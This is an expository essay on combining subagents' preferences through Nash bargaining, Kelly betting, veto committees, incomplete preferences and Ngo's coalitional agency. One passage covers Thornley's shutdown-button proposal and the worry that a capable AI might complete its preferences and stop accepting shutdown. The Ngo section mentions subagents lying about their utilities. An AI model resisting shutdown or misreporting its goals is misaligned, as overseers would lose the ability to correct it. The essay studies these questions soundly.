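There is a short proof when every gain and weight is positive. If an alternative gives gains h₁, h₂, …, its score divided by the original option's score is a geometric average of the ratios hᵢ/gᵢ. A geometric average never exceeds the ordinary average with the same weights, which here equals (v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …) / (v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + …). This fraction is at most 1 because the original option maximizes the weighted sum. The two averages are equal only if all the ratios are the same, so any alternative with different gains scores strictly less.

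Changing the powers can therefore undo a change of zero point. Measured from (0, 0), the 75% lottery gives the parts utilities of 3.5 and 2.25, so it becomes the best choice again if their powers are 7/16 and 9/16. The theorem does not determine the powers, just as Harsanyi's does not determine the weights, so someone has to choose them.

The product does respond more smoothly to that choice. Suppose an agent is dividing $100 between Alice and Bob, who each value every dollar equally. Maximizing a weighted sum gives all the money to one of them, unless the weights balance exactly, in which case every division is equally good. Maximizing the product divides the money in proportion to their powers, so a small change in power moves only a few dollars.

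### Kelly betting as a bargain between future selves

Nash bargaining also explains the Kelly bets in Garrabrant's coin example, where a bettor with $100 gives heads a 60% chance. The parts are the bettor's two future selves, one for heads and one for tails. Each has power equal to its probability, values every dollar equally and takes having no money as its zero point. At even odds, a bet of b dollars on heads scores

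(100 + b)^0.6 × (100 − b)^0.4

This is the geometric expectation of wealth, and it is highest at b = 20, the Kelly bet. Maximizing ordinary expected wealth would put all $100 on heads and leave the tails self with nothing. Garrabrant compares this to giving everything to a utility monster such as Cookie Monster.

Bargaining also works when the odds are slightly unfair, so that betting on both sides wastes money. If a winning dollar earns only 95 cents, bets of $60 on heads and $40 on tails leave $117 after heads and $78 after tails. The Nash solution is to bet about $17.89 on heads and keep the rest, which still leaves $117 after heads but raises the amount after tails to about $82.11.

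The usual argument for Kelly betting concerns long series of bets, after which a Kelly bettor almost certainly has more money than someone who used another strategy. Garrabrant's argument applies even to a single bet, but it assumes that the tails self has a claim to 40% of the money. Someone who only wants to maximize their average wealth has no reason to accept this. The result also depends on each self valuing money linearly. If each self's utility grew with the logarithm of its wealth, the bargain would roughly maximize the expected logarithm of the logarithm of wealth, and the bets would be smaller than Kelly bets. Garrabrant is wary of going that far, partly because a group of bettors would then no longer behave like one bettor with averaged beliefs.

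### One gaming part or five

In another of Garrabrant's examples, two thirds of a person wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. The person could be in any of five types of world, and an hour of effort in world 5 does five times as much good as an hour in world 1. The world-saving part cares about the total good done across all five. Before learning which world they are in, the parts agree on how to spend their time in each.

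If a single gaming part adds up its playing time across the worlds, the best deal is to play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and never in the others. But people who want to play games usually want to play in the world they are actually in, and playing in another possible world doesn't make up for missing out in this one. Garrabrant therefore replaces the single gaming part with five local ones, each of which has power 1/15 and cares only about its own world.

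| World | Share of time spent saving it, with one gaming part | Share with five local gaming parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4/5 |

To check the last column, write pᵢ for the share of time spent saving world i, and S for the total good, p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅. The powers are in the ratio 10 to 1, so the agent maximizes the product of ten copies of S and the five gaming shares 1 − pᵢ. Multiplying each gaming share by 10i doesn't change which plan is best. The fifteen numbers then add up to 150 under every plan, so their geometric mean is at most 10. It reaches 10 when all of them equal 10, which requires pᵢ = (i − 1)/i.

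The gaming side has a total power of one third in both versions, yet the plans are very different. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that replacing a part with identical copies that share its power has no effect, because the copies' exponents add up to the original one. This doesn't apply to the five gaming parts, because each wants something different. The formula doesn't determine what counts as one part, so anyone using it has to decide.

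The zero point matters here too. A simple rule would be to spend two thirds of the time on saving the world and a third on games, whichever world it is. The deal with one gaming part is 20% better than this rule for both sides. The deal with five gaming parts does exactly as much good as the rule and allows more gaming in total, but it leaves only a quarter of the time for games in world 4 and a fifth in world 5. The gaming parts in those two worlds would reject the deal if the rule were their fallback. Garrabrant also sees a possible case for playing more, because the parts in other worlds are not there to enforce the deal.

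### Bargaining over one decision or over all of them

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found a similar problem with a person's actual decisions. In their example, Jenny faces two choices. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She divides her confidence equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing one and strongly favours the donation to reduce extinction risk. Common sense slightly favours helping the homeless and is strongly against killing. The table gives the value of each combination of choices, first for utilitarianism and then for common sense.

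| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, with each theory's worst result as its disagreement point, she tosses a fair coin for each, which is worth 0 on average to both theories. If she bargains over both decisions at once, each theory concedes the one where it has less at stake. She lets two die and funds the work on extinction, which is worth 9 to both.

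Bargaining over everything together is clearly better for both theories, but nobody can plan a whole life as one decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that a usable method should give much the same advice however a person groups decisions. Nash bargaining doesn't do this, but maximizing a weighted sum does, as long as the theories agree that the decisions are separate. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of the weighted sum.

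### When every member gains from joining

A Nash bargain leaves no part below its zero point. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when a stricter condition holds, namely that every member prefers the combined agent's behaviour to its own. They model each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with high probability on the outcomes it favours. The agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability. They chose this utility because training pushes neural networks such as language models to maximize log-probability.

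Adding up these utilities with weights β, and turning the result back into probabilities, gives the logarithmic pool:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × …

For each outcome, this is a geometric expectation over the members, rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution.

For example, suppose two members each give the first of three outcomes a probability of 90%. One member gives the second and third outcomes 8% and 2%, and the other gives them 2% and 8%. The equal-weight pool is about 91.8%, 4.1% and 4.1%. Each member's expected utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360, because pooling shifts probability towards the outcome they both favour. An ordinary average of the distributions, which Lee and colleagues call a linear pool, gives 90%, 5% and 5%, and lowers each member's expected utility to −0.417.

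Lee and colleagues proved that a linear pool can never benefit some members without harming others. A member can gain only from a pool that is more concentrated than its own distribution, and averaging distributions spreads probability out. With only two outcomes, a logarithmic pool can't benefit some members without harming others either. The pool's probability for each outcome lies between the members' own probabilities, and a member gains only if the pool gives more probability than it does to the outcome it already prefers, so two members with different distributions can't both gain. With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit every member of some groups, but for other groups no positive weights achieve this.

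This standard is stricter than a bargainer's because it compares the pool with what each member would do if it had complete control. Two parts that share one body can't both have complete control, so failing the test doesn't mean they would be better off without a deal. Lee and colleagues also proved that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, much as a person's wish for sleep may suffer when the person joins a hard-working team.

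## Testing whether the combined agent holds together

The combined agent has to follow its parts' rule through many decisions in a row. Decision theorists usually test such an agent by looking for a money pump, a series of choices through which the agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. Critch and Russell's agent passes this test because its policy is optimal for a single decision problem, which begins with a hidden coin toss. Garrabrant's agent and Wentworth's committee don't maximize the expected value of a single utility function, so they need a different defence.

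### A committee in which everyone has a veto

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) begins with an agent choosing a pizza. The agent prefers any topping to plain cheese, and it likes pepperoni and mushrooms together best. Between pepperoni alone and mushrooms alone, it prefers whichever it already has. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would swap one for the other if offered a penny. The agent's preferences are incomplete, so no utility function over toppings can represent them.

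A committee of two behaves in the same way if every change needs unanimous consent. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each is indifferent to the other's topping. Both will approve an extra topping, but one of them will veto any swap. Nobody can pump money out of this committee, because every trade it accepts leaves each member at least as well off. A series of trades that ended with the original pizza minus a penny would require some member to approve a loss.

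Wentworth also argued the converse, that any preferences over a finite set of options can be modelled as a committee of this kind, provided they contain no cycles. One can build the committee by listing every ranking of the options that respects the agent's preferences and giving each ranking to one member. If the agent prefers B to A, every member ranks B higher, so the committee accepts a switch from A to B. If the agent has no preference between them, some members rank A higher and others rank B higher, so at least one member vetoes a switch in either direction. The pizza agent needs only two members. The result is about behaviour, so a person who acts like a committee doesn't necessarily have separate agents inside.

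The model also covers preferences that depend on history. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as two different states. The traveller can't move directly from one to the other, so there is no preference between them. A financial market's preferences also depend on history, because past trades determine each trader's wealth, which affects what the market as a whole will buy. A market therefore has no utility function in general, although economists treat markets as the standard example of a system that is hard to exploit.

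The drawback is that a committee's choices depend on where it starts. Take the earlier options X, which gives the parts utilities of 4 and 2, and Y, which gives them 2 and 3. Starting from (1, 1), the committee accepts whichever it gets first and then refuses to change. It would also refuse to give up either one for the Nash solution, a 75% chance of X, because that lottery lowers one part's expected utility from 4 to 3.5 or the other's from 3 to 2.25. (Wentworth left uncertainty for later work, so this assumes that the parts judge lotteries by expected utility.)

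### Contracts between the members

In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued that committee members have a reason to sign away their vetoes. Suppose a two-member committee expects two offers. The first would change their utilities by +4 and −1, and the second by −1 and +4. Each member vetoes the offer that would hurt them, so both offers fail. If they accepted both, each would gain 3.

A contract helps even if only one of the offers will arrive, with an equal chance of either. If the members agree in advance to accept whichever comes, each expects to gain 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. They could do this by agreeing to accept any trade that raises a weighted sum of their utilities. They would then accept either offer if the first member's weight is between 1/5 and 4/5. A committee with this contract can compare any two options, so its preferences are complete, and the weighted sum is its utility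 function.

Another LessWrong post that month made the same point with money. A committee's members disagree about whether A is better than B. A coin flip decides which one the committee gets, and somebody then offers to swap it for the other one plus a dollar. If the members veto the swap, the committee has an even chance of ending up with A or B. If they allow it, the odds are the same and the committee also gets a dollar.

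The members still have to trust each other. If only the first member gives up its veto, it expects to lose 0.5 from the two possible offers, while the second expects to gain 2. Each does better by keeping its veto whatever the other does, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. They need some way to enforce the contract, just as Alice and Bob did when they bet on the colour of the cake.

A commenter also doubted that refusing such trades is always a mistake. Before having children, a person may have no preference between two possible children. After the birth, they would refuse to trade their child for a different one plus half a cent, and wouldn't want to become someone who would accept.

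### Avoiding bad plans without a complete ranking

The argument matters for philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to design an AI that will shut down when somebody presses a button. If incomplete preferences lead to missed gains, a capable AI might not keep its preferences incomplete. Thornley argued in early 2023 that an agent can avoid exploitation without completing its preferences, as long as it never picks an option worse than one it has already turned down.

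Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, developed a similar rule and proved that it works. The agent compares whole plans instead of single trades. It rules out any plan that it likes less than another available plan, and it may choose any of the rest. In the example with two certain offers, there are four plans:

| Plan | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | +3 | +3 |
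| Accept only the first | +4 | −1 |
| Accept only the second | −1 | +4 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

Refusing both offers is worse for both parts than accepting both, so the agent rules it out. None of the other three plans is better for both parts than another, so the agent can follow any of them. If it refuses the first offer, it has to accept the second. The agent never misses a gain that both parts could have had, even though its preferences are still incomplete. But it protects the parts less well than the committee does, since it may accept only the first offer and leave the second part with a loss.

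Wentworth objected to Thornley that small examples implicitly assume most other trades will never come up. Petersen replied that the theorems don't depend on how large or complex the decision problem is. The theorems also cover uncertainty about what will happen.

A harder objection is that the agent may gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but it still doesn't prefer one to the other. Petersen also proved that, if the agent hadn't foreseen some of its choices, it fills in no preferences unless new options appear, and then only a limited number. Commenters answered that the parts could strike all their bargains at the start and lock in a plan, which would only move the problem earlier.

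This disagreement is hard to settle by watching the agent. If it accepts both offers, it acts like an agent that gives the parts equal weight, and if it accepts only the first, it acts like one that gives the first part a weight above 4/5. Petersen's agent differs from these two only in that it would have been equally willing to follow another plan. His proofs show that an agent can avoid bad plans without a utility function. By Wentworth and Lorell's argument, the parts still have a reason to adopt a utility function if they can enforce their contracts.

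### Alice and Bob choose a city

Garrabrant's agent compares every pair of lotteries, but it violates independence. In Garrabrant's example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, where he could try to save the world. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the ones below fit the story. Alice and Bob have equal power, and both have a zero point of 0.

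| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.4 | 16.8 |

If California is out of the question, they choose Boston. If there is an 80% chance of California, they choose Atlanta as the fallback. This reversal violates independence, because both plans contain the same chance of California. They switch because Bob already expects so much from California that losing Boston lowers his expectation by only a small proportion, while Atlanta raises Alice's by a tenth. With these numbers, they switch whenever the chance of California is above 1/9.

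Suppose they choose Atlanta as the fallback, the job falls through, and a stranger offers to switch them to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant argues that the stranger can't exploit them this way because they don't want to switch, even though they would choose Boston over Atlanta in isolation. They are updateless, so they keep to the policy that looked best before they heard about the job, and they still count the worlds in which Bob got it. Garrabrant also suggests that they might do this even if they had never discussed a fallback, by following the policy they would have chosen if they had thought about it.

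*On The Independence Axiom* (Ihor, 2026) defends this reply with a result from the economist Peter Hammond (1988). Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it always follows through on its plans and chooses, at each point, only by what can still happen. An agent can therefore violate independence safely by giving up the second condition. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. The couple could instead predict that they will switch to Boston and plan around it, but then they would have to settle for the plan that scores 16.8. Thornley pointed out in the comments that agents who plan in this way can still lose something they could have kept without giving anything up.

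Thornley also relayed a dilemma for resolute choice. When the job falls through, either the couple prefer Boston and act against that preference, or they have come to prefer Atlanta and are no longer defending the preferences they started with. Ihor answers that a preference about the whole course of events doesn't have to change halfway through. That seems right for Garrabrant's couple if they still care about what Bob would have had in California, but the dilemma applies again if they have stopped caring about it.

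### Could the couple have a single utility function?

A commenter proposed restoring independence by including the job offer in the description of each outcome. "Atlanta after a missed offer" could then be better than "Boston after a missed offer", even though Boston is better when there was no offer. Ihor objects that this makes the axiom impossible to violate, because any pattern of choices can satisfy it if the outcomes are described in enough detail.

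If the couple's chance of California had been only 10%, Boston would have been the better fallback, by 5.6 to 5.51. So the description must include how likely the missed offer was, as well as the offer itself.

The couple could still act through an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. The weighted sum corresponding to the Nash solution gives Alice a weight of about 79% and Bob about 21%. With these weights, California scores 3.69, Atlanta 2.58 and Boston 2. An agent built with these weights before the news would move to Atlanta if the job fell through, and would turn down the stranger's offer. The couple violate independence when they choose the weights, because the weights depend on Bob's chance of getting the job.

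Another critic suggested that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston. Garrabrant agreed that if they could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum of their utilities and then make a side payment. But Garrabrant had deliberately chosen a decision too big for easy compensation.

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains why transfers make a difference. Alice and Bob have 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. If they can only divide the tokens, the Nash solution gives them 50 each, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. If they can also pay each other, Bob takes all the tokens and gives Alice $500 million. When both value money linearly and have enough of it to make such payments, Nash bargaining always maximizes the total and splits the gain equally. A commenter thought an equal split gave Bob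 too little credit for being able to get a better price.

If Alice and Bob could transfer utility one for one, Atlanta and Boston would each be worth 4 in total, and the chance of California would no longer affect the choice between them. The reversal therefore depends on the lack of a good way to compensate the loser. Parts of one person often lack one because they have no money of their own, although they may be able to trade time or attention.

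Another objection uses Harsanyi's theorem to argue that the product is a useful procedure for a group, but that only a weighted sum deserves to count as the group's preferences. Garrabrant asked whether the critic thought that Bob could have preferences but the couple couldn't, and if so, why. This is a good question, because Bob may have conflicting parts too. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't settle whether the couple should obey independence, since it assumes that they do.

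### Choices that leave everyone worse off

Gustafsson (2022) raises a more serious problem in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*. Ex-ante prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people whose expected well-being is low. Garrabrant's formula has the same structure, because the logarithm of its score is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the parts' expected utilities.

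In a numerical version of Gustafsson's case, a fair coin decides which of two choices Alice and Bob will face. After heads, they can have 4 each, or Alice can have 7 and Bob 2. After tails, they can have 4 each, or Alice can have 2 and Bob 7. If they wait for the toss and then maximize the product of their payoffs, they always take the equal option, because 4 × 4 = 16 is more than 7 × 2 = 14. But before the toss, each would expect 4.5 from a plan of always taking the unequal option, which is more than the 4 they get.

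An updateless couple avoids this by choosing the plan before the toss, when the unequal options score 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. Gustafsson finds this solution arbitrary because it depends on which moment counts as the beginning. If each person plans from the first choice they face, and Alice chooses after heads and Bob after tails, both plan after the toss and the problem comes back. If everyone plans from the beginning of time, some people may have no well-defined expectation, because they might never have existed.

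Gustafsson also objects that, after heads, the couple would knowingly give Alice 7 and Bob 2 when they could have had 4 each. That is a strange way to give priority to the worse off, though less strange for Garrabrant, whose couple care about fairness across both results of the toss. But Garrabrant doesn't say how far back the couple should go. If Alice had once had a good chance of a wonderful job in Atlanta, before they heard about California, counting that chance could change the choice back to Boston.

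### Comparing the three models

| | Critch and Russell | Garrabrant | Wentworth's committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Each principal has its own | Shared, or each part has its own | Left out |
| Weights | Chosen at the start, then shift with the evidence | Fixed powers | None |
| Veto | None once the agent starts | None, but no part expects less than its zero point | Every part has one |
| Lotteries | May be needed to reach some compromises | Can be strictly better than every outcome in them | Left out |
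| Single utility function | Yes, if beliefs are shared | Not in general | No, unless the parts sign a contract |

In the 2026 post, Ihor also tries to use Kelly betting as an argument against independence. He argues that bettors should maximize the long-run growth of their wealth, and that the right formula depends on how wealth grows. Commenters replied that a Kelly bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and that the logarithm is an ordinary utility function. Ihor answered that other patterns of growth call for other formulas. The couple are a clearer example, because no single utility function over the three cities is consistent with both of their choices.

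### Ngo's coalitional agents

Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the work on pooling with Lee, builds on Garrabrant's argument in what he calls coalitional agency. In 2024 he suggested that increasingly intelligent AIs might keep many goals, held together by agreements between subagents, instead of converging on one simple goal. A less capable subagent could keep its influence through an agreement it secured early on.

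In 2025 Ngo asked what agreement such subagents would make. Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities can give one of them everything, as it did when Alice and Bob divided $100. If they tossed a coin instead, the loser would want to back out. Subagents might also lie about their utilities to get a better deal. Ngo therefore looked for procedures that give each subagent a reason to be honest and to keep participating, such as letting one person cut a cake and the other choose. For more complex agents, he suggested prediction markets to combine beliefs, auctions to choose plans and voting to settle values.

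A commenter objected that two merging AIs would want a Pareto-optimal deal, and that these deals are exactly the ones that maximize a weighted sum of the AIs' utilities. Ngo replied that a married couple could avoid every inconsistent decision by making one spouse a dictator who promises to consider the other's wishes, but the other spouse would have little reason to trust that promise. Most couples would rather share power and accept some inefficiency. Another commenter proposed that two AIs could build their successor together while watching each other. Ngo thought this would work if their goals were written explicitly, but not if the goals were inside a neural network that nobody could interpret.

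Ngo's procedures reduce the temptation to break an agreement but don't remove it. For agreements between earlier and later versions of the same agent, Ngo suggests an argument from symmetry. An agent that breaks its past self's promises can hardly expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. Ngo presents this as a possibility to investigate and has not proved that rational agents would accept it.
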